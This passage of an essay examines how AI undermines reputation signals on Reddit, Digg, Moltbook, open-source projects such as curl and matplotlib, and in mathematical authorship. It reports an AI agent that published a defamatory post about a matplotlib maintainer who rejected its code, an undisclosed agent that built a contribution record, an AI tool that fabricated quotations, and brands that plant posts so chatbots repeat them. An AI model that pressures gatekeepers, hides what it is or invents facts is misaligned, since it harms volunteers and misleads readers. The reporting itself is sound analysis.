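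Reddit caught some of the accounts, although Novaknown concludes that nobody did and the draft reports that no user ever suggested the comments were AI-written. When the moderators published their list, only 13 accounts were still active, which suggests that Reddit had already removed about 20 of the 33. In Deccan Herald's *University of Zurich scientists made Reddit users AI test subjects*, Lee says that the company detected many of the fake accounts. But the accounts it removed had already posted and earned deltas, which were a sign to readers that a stranger's argument was worth taking seriously.

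### Digg

Digg was an early rival of Reddit that also let users vote stories onto its front page. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back in 2025 with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian. They opened a test version to the public in January 2026 and closed it in March. Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, explained on the home page that the site had within hours attracted spammers trying to raise their pages' search rankings. Digg banned thousands of accounts and used its own and outside tools, but bots kept coming. Engadget's *Digg shuts down for a 'hard reset'* reports that Mezzell admitted the company could no longer trust the site's votes or comments.

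This is the company's own account of its failure, and nobody outside Digg has shown how many of its votes were false. A start-up that is laying off much of its staff would rather blame bots than a lack of interest, though both may have been true. The explanation is still plausible, because a new site that ranks by votes has few honest voters to outnumber the cheats and no history to help tell them apart. Suppose a good story on such a site gets 15 honest votes. Someone with 20 fake accounts can put any story above it. On a subreddit where popular posts get 5,000 votes, the same 20 accounts can only help a new post get noticed.

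Digg could not have launched with a minimum karma requirement for voting, because no account on a new site has karma. Inviting only people whom existing members vouched for would have protected the votes but slowed the site's growth. Mezzell promised that the next version would be "genuinely different" without saying how. A small team stayed to build it, and Rose rejoined full-time.

### Reddit's checks on suspicious accounts

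Reddit has the history and user base that Digg lacked, and it kept votes when it responded to bots that year. On 25 March 2026 it introduced human checks for accounts it suspects of being bots. According to Novaknown, the signals it uses include an account's activity and technical signs such as how fast it posts. The owner can respond with a passkey (a login credential stored on a phone or computer), a face scan on their own phone, or World ID, a credential meant to show that its holder is a unique human. Some countries and US states also require a government document. Reddit was removing about 100,000 accounts a day at the time.

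Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, said the aim was to confirm "there is a person behind the account", not to learn who it is. Checking only suspicious accounts spares other users, which matters on a site where people discuss illnesses and abusive partners under invented names. But an account that posts at a human pace may never be checked, and the Zurich software already waited a random time before each comment.

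An account that passes the check may still post AI-written text, which Reddit permits, although individual subreddits may forbid it. Novaknown argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed, since a researcher was running each of them. A passkey or a face scan on a phone shows that a person is present, but not that they run only one account, so a few researchers could probably have got all 33 through. Strict proof of personhood would limit each researcher to one account, but Reddit asks for that only if the owner chooses World ID. The check does make it harder to run thousands of accounts unattended, because a person has to respond whenever one of them comes under suspicion.

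A high position on Reddit has become more valuable. OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, pay for access to Reddit's posts, and chatbots cite the site more than almost any other. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes brands that plant posts disguised as ordinary users' opinions so that chatbots will repeat them. Reddit uses its own AI to look for these posts. A shopper who asks a chatbot for the best mattress may then be told what "people on Reddit" recommend, without seeing which account made the recommendation or the votes that raised it.

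Novaknown estimates that it takes about 40 cents' worth of upvotes to lift a planted post to the level that chatbots tend to quote. The estimate is rough because it combines one seller's price with a marketing company's study, but even a cost a hundred times higher, $40, would be a trivial advertising budget. Reddit's votes have become more convertible without any change to its rules, because companies outside the site began treating them as evidence.

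*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments had been covertly posting on r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, to influence chatbots' answers. In May 2026 the moderators banned all new posts on both subjects. The ban stops the sellers, but it also stops honest users from warning each other there about bad products. Volunteer moderators have few milder options when they can't tell customers from companies.

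### Moltbook

Reddit tries to keep machines from passing as people. Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, copied Reddit's system of posts, votes and karma for a site where only AI agents were supposed to take part. These agents are programs that use a language model to act on their owners' behalf. The owner installs a set of instructions that make the agent fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server at regular intervals and work through it, reading, commenting and sometimes posting.

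Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. They measured the concentration of karma with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one account has everything. They give 0.966 in one place and 0.935 in another, and either figure means that a small share of accounts held nearly all the karma. The median agent had 1 karma and the average agent had 29. The top five accounts had 551,000 in total, roughly a sixth of all karma, and averaged only ten posts each. The account with the most karma, 235,000, had posted four times.

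Concentration alone wouldn't prove cheating, since a few authors also collect most of the citations in science. But karma on Moltbook had almost no relation to how active an agent was (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match), and longer posts got hardly more votes than short ones (0.06). Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the top accounts didn't earn their karma and that somebody allocated it from outside.

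Faulty software may also have inflated the scores. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied Moltbook's first nine days and found a post that publicised a flaw in the voting system, with code that sent 50 votes at once. Their dataset has only 27,269 agents but includes posts with more than 700,000 upvotes. Zerhoudi's team, whose data runs into March, found no post with more than 7,858, so Moltbook may have corrected the scores in between.

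Those inflated posts also affect one of Zhang's more alarming findings. Posts that the team's software classed as attacks, such as appeals to other agents to throw off human control, scored six times as high on average as ordinary posts. But four posts, with nearly 2.8 million points between them, account for more than half of the attack posts' average. The finding is therefore weak evidence that agents preferred such posts, and may mainly reflect which ones somebody chose to inflate.

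Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone and counted about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. One person could register any number of agents. In Li's sample of more than 400,000 comments, four accounts had written 32 percent. Zhang's team found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts, in 13.7 percent of agents. One message, meant to create units of a cryptocurrency, appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. The team's method would miss a careful operator, so the true share of coordinated agents could be higher.

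Li also tried to infer from the timing of posts when humans were directing agents, since an agent following its checklist should post at regular intervals and one that a person keeps prompting should post irregularly. Three of the six stories that made Moltbook famous, among them agents founding a religion and calling for war on humanity, began with accounts that looked human-prompted. One was mixed, and two had posted too little to classify. Li calls the stories overwhelmingly human-driven, a stronger conclusion than three out of six supports.

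Li's test is also doubtful, because it would classify a script that posts in bursts as a person. Zerhoudi's team looked at the 100 most active agents still posting in March and found that 99 had irregular timing. They posted in bursts, often less than a second apart, which no human could do by hand. Wiz's count of owners doesn't depend on timing, and it is enough to show that an upvote on Moltbook could not be taken as an independent opinion.

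Independent agents might not have produced useful votes either. On Reddit, 10 to 20 percent of votes are downvotes, but posts on Moltbook got only 6 downvotes for every 1,000 upvotes, and 97 percent of comments got no upvotes. Karma still affected who got attention. Posts by agents with more than 1,000 karma drew a response 96 percent of the time, while newcomers with none were largely invisible. So an agent with unearned standing got more attention, as Doctorow's bullies did, although hardly anyone had judged its work.

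The agents of early 2026 kept little memory between sessions and had nothing to gain from voting well, so better agents might judge posts more carefully. But Zerhoudi and colleagues traced much of the voting behaviour to the instructions. Moltbook advised agents to "upvote good posts", and they mostly ignored the advice until it became a step in the checklist they fetched from the server. Whoever edits that checklist can change how thousands of accounts vote without creating any fake accounts.

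## AI agents as contributors to open-source software

On Moltbook, agents collected karma from votes cast with little thought. In open-source projects, someone who knows the code normally has to approve an agent's work before it is merged. Publishing a package on npm needs no such approval, which is why tea's spam packages got in so easily.

### How contributors earn standing

Most open-source projects keep their code on the website GitHub. Anyone can copy a project, change the copy and propose the change to the original by opening a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, reads the proposal, may ask for corrections, and then merges it into the code or closes it. A merged change puts the contributor's picture on the project's page and adds to the activity calendar on their profile. People who do good work for long enough may become maintainers, with the right to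 alter the code.

A record of contributions is also useful outside the project. *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (Neil, 2026) calls successful contributions "a kind of currency", because recruiters look for candidates on GitHub and hiring managers read their profiles. People who report security flaws usually get a credit in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which serves a similar purpose. A merged change should be better evidence of good work than a citation, since a maintainer has checked it. But a recruiter who only counts contributions can't distinguish a rewritten network layer from a punctuation fix.

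Neil, who maintains an open-source project, received three pull requests in 2026 from someone who had contributed almost nothing on GitHub since late 2018. Each one fixed spelling or grammar in comments, the notes programmers leave in code for one another. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had made the corrections, and all of them were correct. Neil closed the pull requests without replying because he thought the contributor wanted to fill out their GitHub profile, and he concedes that this may have been unreasonable. He guessed the motive from the account's history, which might have looked the same for a shy beginner.

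GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes how programmers once had to join a project's mailing list, learn its customs and format their changes by hand. This kept out people who didn't care, along with many who would have been useful. GitHub deliberately removed much of that effort with pull requests, and AI can now produce a pull request in seconds. According to the essay, contributions now take less effort to create but no less to review.

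### The xz backdoor

The most serious known abuse of reputation in open source began before AI agents could write software. Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, as an unpaid hobby. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small improvements. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) found nothing malicious in the first ones.

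Other people then began to press Collin. *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, by Google researcher Russ Cox, reconstructs the emails. In April 2022 "Jigar Kumar" complained that one of Tan's changes was taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for his slowness, wrote that his resources were "too limited" and said that Tan might have a bigger role in future. *Closing the Chain* (2025) calls Kumar and Ens suspected sockpuppets. Nobody has proved who wrote their emails, but they all put pressure on Collin that helped Tan.

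By December 2022 Tan was merging changes alone, since a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). In July 2023 Tan turned off a feature in the project's automated security tests, one of the steps that made the coming attack harder to see, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). In February 2024 Tan hid a backdoor, a secret way into other people's computers, in files that looked like test data. On affected Linux machines, the holder of a secret key could have run commands through the program that handles remote logins. The developer Andres Freund disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024 after investigating slow logins, before it had reached most users.

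Tan had by then written more than 500 changes for several projects. Most of those in XZ Utils are still there, according to *Beneath the Mask* (2025), so the record was fairly accurate about the work but badly misleading about Tan's intentions. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) concludes that telling such a contributor from an enthusiastic honest one remains a significant challenge.

The apparent sockpuppets made a tired volunteer feel that he was failing his users, and Tan was there to help. They did not praise Tan or add to any score. This is the persuasion attack directed at a gatekeeper, and before AI it took a lot of time and effort. Someone had to do good technical work for more than a year to gain control and then wait another year to use it.

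### Kai Gritun

In February 2026 the security company Socket described an account that had built a reputation much faster. The account, named Kai Gritun, opened 103 pull requests in 95 projects within two weeks, and its profile did not disclose that an AI agent was doing the work. Maintainers merged some of the changes, and the account then cited them as credentials when it offered its services for pay.

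No single project's maintainers would have noticed, because the 103 proposals were spread over 95 projects, and at least 87 of those received exactly one. The maintainer of such a project would have seen a small fix from an unfamiliar programmer, which is ordinary, and would have had to open the account's profile to see the other 102.

Maintainers accepted some of the work after review, and it improved their software, so not all of it was fake contribution. The accepted work was also fair evidence of what the agent could do for a paying customer. But the record was misleading about who was accountable for the work, because people who read a list of merged changes assume that a person learned from making them, can explain them and will be embarrassed if they break. A client who hired Kai Gritun on that assumption would not have known whom to hold responsible.

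Jia Tan's case is a reason to care about this even when the code is good, because the attacker earned trust through useful work and later abused it. An agent could earn trust the same way in hundreds of small projects at once, using some computing time, and the attacker would no longer need a skilled programmer for each target. No published case shows an AI agent doing this deliberately, and it would still take months in each project, since Collin did not hand over control after one good fix.

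### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Another agent attacked a volunteer maintainer who had rejected its code. In February 2026 the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, used a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun to propose a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that gets about 130 million downloads a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act by itself on its owner's computer. The maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, closed the proposal because matplotlib requires that a human understand any new code.

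The agent then published a blog post about him and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected change. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's account and parts of the post, which accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". The agent had searched his past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy, and Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as facts. He described the post as the agent's attempt to bully its way into the software by damaging his reputation.

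The agent apologised the next day and wrote that it would do better about reading a project's policies, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. It continued to propose changes to other projects.

Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the episode a "social experiment". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator ran the agent on a separate virtual machine and switched between models from several companies so that no company could see everything the agent did. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. Shambaugh's *The Operator Came Forward* records that when the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator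 denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

The agent also had a personality file, which the operator published. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down. It contains none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. Shambaugh finds it easy to see how those instructions could have produced the post.

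It is uncertain whether the agent acted alone. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought the post looked like something such an agent might do, but noted that an operator can easily prompt an agent to do it while staying in full control. The operator had an obvious reason to deny ordering the post and, being anonymous, cannot be properly questioned. Still, the operator's story is believable, because the operator told the agent to blog often, gave it a file that rewards defiance and refused to be consulted. These were all the operator's choices, so the story is a weak defence.

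The attack did not get the code merged, but how much it hurt Shambaugh is harder to say. In his follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post rather than his. This is his impression of the comments he happened to read, and some of the commenters were objecting to matplotlib's policy, but many evidently believed a false account of his motives.

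Some asked why Shambaugh hadn't merged the code if it was good. The task carried the label "good first issue", which projects use for easy jobs they set aside for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than the change would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to merge. One reader replied that a human beginner would also have been annoyed to do the work and then lose it, which is fair. The reader also argued that rejecting the code on technical grounds would have avoided the quarrel. That assumes maintainers should do a full technical review for a contributor the rules already exclude, which is work the rules were written to spare them.

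On 13 February Ars Technica published a story about the attack with quotations from Shambaugh that he had never said or written. He guesses that the reporter's AI tool couldn't open his blog, which blocks such tools, and made up plausible sentences instead. Two days later Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) retracted the story and admitted that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations. The site apologised to Shambaugh and, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, fired the reporter.

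Ars Technica had a reputation to protect and corrected the record within days, while the agent's operator had nothing comparable at stake and has never been identified. Shambaugh argues that hiring, journalism and law all rest on the assumptions that reputation is hard to build and hard to destroy, and that someone can trace each action to a person. The Ars Technica case supports his point about tracing, because accountability worked once a known publication was responsible. An attack like the agent's takes almost no effort to write and carries almost no penalty, so by the inequality for when faking is worthwhile, even a small chance of success may be enough for someone who wants to punish a gatekeeper.

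### What the flood costs maintainers

Most AI contributors are less dramatic, but there are many more of them. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that a popular project used to get two or three reports of flaws a week, while some now get hundreds at once. He suggested that each report may take two to eight hours of a maintainer's unpaid time. Two or three reports would then take 4 to 24 hours a week, while a hundred would take 200 to 800 hours, or five to twenty weeks of full-time work for one person.

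These are one expert's estimates, and a maintainer can dismiss obvious nonsense faster than that. Reports from individual maintainers are consistent with them, though. *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* (Geerling, 2026) describes a rise in poor AI-written pull requests across the more than 300 projects Geerling manages. James Ranson, who maintains a smaller project called Trickster, told Axios that he and others were "just praying that we don't become the next target". According to Robinson, many people who send AI-written reports also can't answer questions about them, so the maintainer has to do the investigation that the reporter skipped.

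The best-documented case is curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and many other devices. Daniel Stenberg has led it for almost thirty years. In May 2026, his *The pressure* described security reports arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. He was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

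### Curl without a bounty

Curl also provides a rare test of whether money causes the flood of AI-written reports. In April 2019 it started a bug bounty, which pays people who find security flaws. The programme paid about $101,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, an average of roughly $1,160 each. An AI-written report costs very little to produce, so someone with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right could expect to earn about $12 on average by sending one. If the report was rejected, the sender lost little, perhaps an account.

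Before AI, more than 15 percent of the reports submitted to curl's bug bounty described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, blamed careless AI-written reports and people who argued endlessly for weak findings. He ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 and moved reports from HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, to GitHub. He considered charging a fee per report but decided against it, because international payments are a nuisance and a fee would put off some people with real findings.

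| Period | Bounty? | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | Yes | Fairly steady | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| February 2026, on GitHub | No | Much lower | No figure published |
| March and April 2026, back on HackerOne | No | About double 2025 | 15–16% |
| July 2026 | No | Curl accepted none | – |

At first the change appeared to work. In late February, Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the inflow of reports had "dried out substantially", though he suspected that some people hadn't found the new address. GitHub's system for private reports also lacked features his team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

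The flood of reports then returned. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), slop was no longer a problem, almost every report involved AI, and most were very good. The volume was about twice that of 2025, so the money cannot have been what kept it high.

The evidence suggests that ending the bounty wasn't what improved the quality of the reports. When Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other projects saw the same trend, people from more than two dozen said yes, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. Those projects did not all drop a bounty that winter. Better AI models would explain a change that reached all of them, and Axios reported that Anthropic's newest model had just found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source code. The bounty may not explain the original flood of reports either. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes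 that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their volumes stayed roughly flat while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg still suspected the money but said he couldn't explain the difference.

Joshua Rogers, who uses AI tools to find flaws and checks them before reporting them, welcomed the end of curl's bug bounties, according to Elektroniktidningen's *cURL removes bug bounties*. He would presumably have kept reporting without them. Other reporters also had a reason to continue, because the finder of a confirmed flaw still gets public credit.

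Better reports didn't lighten the curl team's work, because the team had far more real problems to fix and still had many reports to turn down. Fewer than 5 of every 100 reports in 2025 were vulnerabilities. For every 100 reports curl received that year, it would have received about 200 over the same length of time in 2026. About 31 of those would be vulnerabilities and, at the 43 percent rate Stenberg later gave for the year, about 86 would be ordinary bugs. The other 83 or so would be neither, such as duplicates and harmless oddities.

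In July 2026 the curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes relief within days, time for neglected work and no complaints. He doesn't know whether attackers gained from the pause, but he would be surprised if they did. The team feared reporters would save up their findings for August, but it received only seven reports in the first week back, one of them a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (August 8, 2026).

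The relief did not last, and since 26 October curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where volunteers can help assess and fix them. Public reporting gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users update, so serious flaws are still reported privately. Stenberg calls the change a survival strategy and says over 90 percent of submissions in the last few years were below the serious level.

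Days later Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* says the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three weren't bugs. One report proposed a fix that would have introduced the flaw the report warned about. But a researcher at Anthropic had used the same service to find one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for a long time. People often advise Stenberg to ignore AI-written reports, and he replies that ignoring real flaws would betray curl's users. By November 2026 the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust*.

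Most of curl's reporters now deserve the credit they get, but the project still has too few maintainers to keep up with their reports. Raymond's account of the gift economy left out this shortage of people to receive contributions.

### Gates

Projects have responded by restricting who may contribute and how. Since early 2026, GitHub has let projects accept pull requests only from approved collaborators or switch them off. Projects can also temporarily limit the activity of certain users. GitHub is considering requiring each pull request to link to an existing issue and using AI to check pull requests against a project's guidelines. Geerling noted that pull requests had made GitHub popular and that projects would now close them off.

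Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, wrote Vouch, a tool that keeps people from taking part in a project until a trusted maintainer has vouched for them. Ghostty itself has moved towards accepting code by invitation, after a discussion. Collin came to rely on Jia Tan in a similar way, but here the decision is written down and every would-be contributor needs approval.

Vouching makes a new account useless until someone vouches for it, which removes most of the benefit of creating accounts in bulk. The system depends on maintainers being careful. If one good fix is enough to earn a vouch, an agent like Kai Gritun can get vouched for, and if projects accept each other's vouches, an account approved by the least careful maintainer is trusted by every project.

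*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub and found rules on AI contributions in 118. Of those 118, 60 welcome AI help, 32 permit it and 26 discourage or ban it. Across all 118, 60 require contributors to disclose AI help and 88 require a human to check the work. The study searched the usual guideline files, so it would have missed rules kept elsewhere, and small projects may differ from popular ones.

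Only 26 of 1,000 projects ban AI-generated contributions, and their reasons vary. Immich, a photo storage program, asks people not to send code generated by a language model because it needs too much back-and-forth. Mastodon, the social network, wants to protect genuine human interaction. Ghostty allows AI but requires contributors to name the tool, say how much it did, and understand the code well enough to explain it without AI. Other projects ask for disclosure when AI wrote a "significant" or "substantial" part. Hora and Robbes found these words too vague to guide contributors.

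A disclosure rule relies on the honesty of the person it is meant to control. It probably works on well-meaning contributors and gives maintainers a quick reason to close a proposal, as matplotlib's did. It could not have caught the agent Kai Gritun, because the maintainers didn't know they were dealing with an agent.

| Response | Would it have stopped Jia Tan? | Kai Gritun? | The matplotlib agent? |
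|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests from collaborators only | No, Tan won trust by email | Yes | Yes, but not its blog post |
| Vouching or invitation | Probably not, since Collin trusted Tan | Until someone vouched for the account | Very likely, but not its blog post |
| Ban on AI work or a human required | No, Tan was probably human | Only if the account admitted what it was | It did, and the attack followed |

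None of these would have stopped the xz backdoor. A rule that a second maintainer must approve every change would have made the attack harder, but XZ Utils had only one other maintainer, who was overworked. Many small projects don't have a second maintainer.

### Honest newcomers

GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can do the most harm to first-time contributors who act in good faith, so it keeps the restrictions optional. Projects can easily overlook this harm because they never hear from the people they turn away.

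In a hypothetical project, the maintainers have 20 hours a month to review proposals from strangers, and each review takes half an hour. Before AI, the project received 20 proposals a month, 8 of them worth merging, and reading them all took 10 hours. Now it receives 200, and 16 are worth merging, because AI tools help honest people too. Reading them all would take 100 hours. If the maintainers read 40 at random, they will find about three good ones, and an honest newcomer's chance of being read falls from certainty to one in five.

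If those maintainers closed the project to strangers, each month they would lose three good changes and save 20 hours, in which they could probably write more than three changes themselves. But over a year or two, they would also lose the newcomers who would have taken over when they grew tired. XZ Utils had a single tired maintainer, who had little choice about whom to trust. Keeping strangers out may therefore leave projects more dependent on the few people already inside.

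Maintainers have to judge newcomers by the traits that agents can now imitate most easily. A beginner typically has no ties to the project and offers a small, tidy correction. The same was true of Neil's unwelcome contributor and Kai Gritun. Projects such as Python and Kubernetes put their effort into guides, mentoring and clearly labelled starting tasks. These help people who want to learn, but the matplotlib agent also found its task through such a label.

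GitHub would like to give people more credit for work other than code, such as sorting through bug reports or improving documentation. WordPress already does this by hand, through credits it calls "props". This would give newcomers more ways to start contributing, though an agent can sort bug reports too. Ghostty requires contributors to explain their own changes, which is harder to do with an agent, provided somebody asks follow-up questions and the contributor has to answer in person. That conversation takes longer than reading the change, and projects would not have time to have it with everyone who writes to them.

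## Credit in mathematics when AI proves theorems

Ghostty asks contributors to explain their code partly because a maintainer can't easily tell whether the code is any good. Mathematicians can often check a proof by machine. If it is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer checks every step and rejects the proof if there is a gap. AI-proved theorems that pass are real contributions, unlike the empty packages that collected tea's points. They have still upset mathematicians, who award jobs and honours by esteem, because a correct proof is no longer good evidence about the person who signed it.

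### What a theorem used to show

Few people could prove a hard theorem, and those who could usually spent months or years learning the area first. A hiring committee could therefore treat a theorem as a sign of skill and effort, and assume that its author understood the subject well enough to teach it and find the next problem.

Publication records were imperfect evidence of merit even before AI. Papers in theoretical computer science list their authors alphabetically, so a committee can't tell from the order who contributed what. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist and former department chair, complains in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that young researchers increasingly publish results just good enough for a conference to accept. He quotes the saying "Deans can't read but they can count." In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) argues that the part of mathematics machines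 now produce was always a by-product of the work, and that the field's reward system treated it as the main product long before AI.

AI makes the evidence much weaker. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models can produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. In an invented example, 100 people apply for a post and 20 of them are strong, meaning they would do good independent work.

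| | Strong applicants with a good theorem | Other applicants with one | Chance that an applicant with one is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 75% |
| With AI | 18 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 27% |

A committee that picked at random would choose a strong applicant 20 percent of the time, so the theorem now barely helps it identify one. The theorem is still true and may be just as useful to other mathematicians.

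### Two proofs from November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers and carries a $1 million prize. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge published the formal proof the same day, as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

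A few days later Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the permanent, a sum computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the better-known determinant is ad − bc. For large tables, both sums have an enormous number of terms. Mathematicians have long known a shortcut for computing the determinant, and the new proofs establish that the permanent has none. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic published first and OpenAI followed within hours, both with proofs checked in Lean. Mathematicians traditionally credit whoever finds a result first, but when two companies publish hours apart, the first to publish may not have been the first to find a proof.

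AI also produces ordinary papers in bulk. OpenAI released 712 papers on 6 October, and many readers complained about the writing. Fortnow replies in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that people write unclear proofs too. He says he gave up on fully understanding several famous ones and trusted the authors and other readers instead. Nobody can question an unreleased model at a conference, but Fortnow notes that readers can now ask another AI for help with a difficult step.

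### Claiming esteem for real work

The invented scientist with 380 citations had contributed nothing, and anyone who read the papers could have found that out. Suppose instead that a doctoral student types one prompt, gets a correct proof of an open problem and publishes it as three years of solitary work. The proof is as useful to other mathematicians as if the student had done that work. Only the claim about who did it is false, and neither a referee nor Lean can detect that by checking the proof.

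This kind of cheating also harms different people. Readers of the proof lose nothing, but an honest rival may lose a job, and a university may hire someone who can't do the work. In the inequality for when faking is worthwhile, the account and the content take the student almost no money or effort, and the reward is a career. The student is risking a reputation under a real name, so the deterrent depends on the chance of getting caught. Asking the student about the proof might raise that chance, but checking the proof more carefully will not.

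In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes asking models for references, counterexamples and proofs, then having two or three other models look for mistakes before he reads the argument critically himself. He sees no good reason to let a machine prove a lemma but not the main theorem. A mathematician who works like this and discloses it deceives nobody, but a committee still has to decide how much esteem the work deserves.

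AI proofs can also take credit away from earlier mathematicians, even when nobody intends it, because models trained on published mathematics often fail to cite the work they draw on.

### Who signs the paper

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) raises that complaint and reserves credit for humans. Sixteen scholars wrote it over the eight months after a conference in Leiden. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed. Under the declaration, the person who gets credit for a theorem must also answer for its errors and missing references, which a model cannot do in a way that has consequences for it.

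The rule is awkward when no human did much, because either someone gets full credit for typing a question or the theorem has no author. Some mathematicians refused to sign the declaration because they would sometimes credit an AI system for a valid proof. Michael Harris, who co-wrote it, replied in *Quick clarification on authorship* that human authorship is a political position, and that nobody can deduce it from a universal concept of the author. His defence has some merit, because authorship helps to decide who gets posts and grants, which don't matter for a model.

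AI companies follow other conventions. When an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in May 2026, the paper named the company as its author. Will Sawin of Princeton soon improved the result in a paper under his own name. A reader of Computational Complexity (2026), the blog Fortnow shares with Bill Gasarch, pointed out that Anthropic then announced a different disproof with "Claude" as the author. Other readers argued about which human deserved credit for OpenAI's proof. One suggested whoever wrote the prompt, and another replied that, according to the paper, an AI had written it.

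Fortnow proposes a compromise in *Authorship in the AI Age*. Once a company releases a model to the public, the model would count as a tool. People who use it, even with a single prompt, should disclose its role but need not list its maker as a co-author. This makes clear who should be listed as an author, but it would let a student who entered one prompt be the sole author, so readers would have to give authorship less weight.

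When a company signs a proof, readers know who is responsible for mistakes, but a university can't tell which employees had the ideas. Naming Claude as the author may describe the work more accurately, but a university can't make Claude a professor. In both cases most of the esteem goes to the company, which can use it to attract customers and investment. The Leiden Declaration objects that AI companies use mathematics to advertise the general reasoning ability of their products.

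*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), published on 11 September by Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, makes a broader objection. It appeared a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. In the past, a famous solution led to talks, discussion and simpler proofs, and ideally to a textbook that a student could follow. They say AI companies now often rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or citing earlier work properly. They also warn that ideas from AI will never become part of mathematics unless people are willing to develop them.

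More than 7,000 people signed within a week. The medallists warn that mathematicians will come to understand less, but they offer no evidence that this is already happening. The outcome will depend heavily on whether universities reward people who explain proofs that machines found.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicts that the medallists' objections will look weaker over time. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. He gives a good example, though his employer has a stake in the answer. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, a proof thousands of pages long that no individual can fully absorb. People may also have to work together to interpret an AI's proof, and he doesn't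 regard that as a defect.

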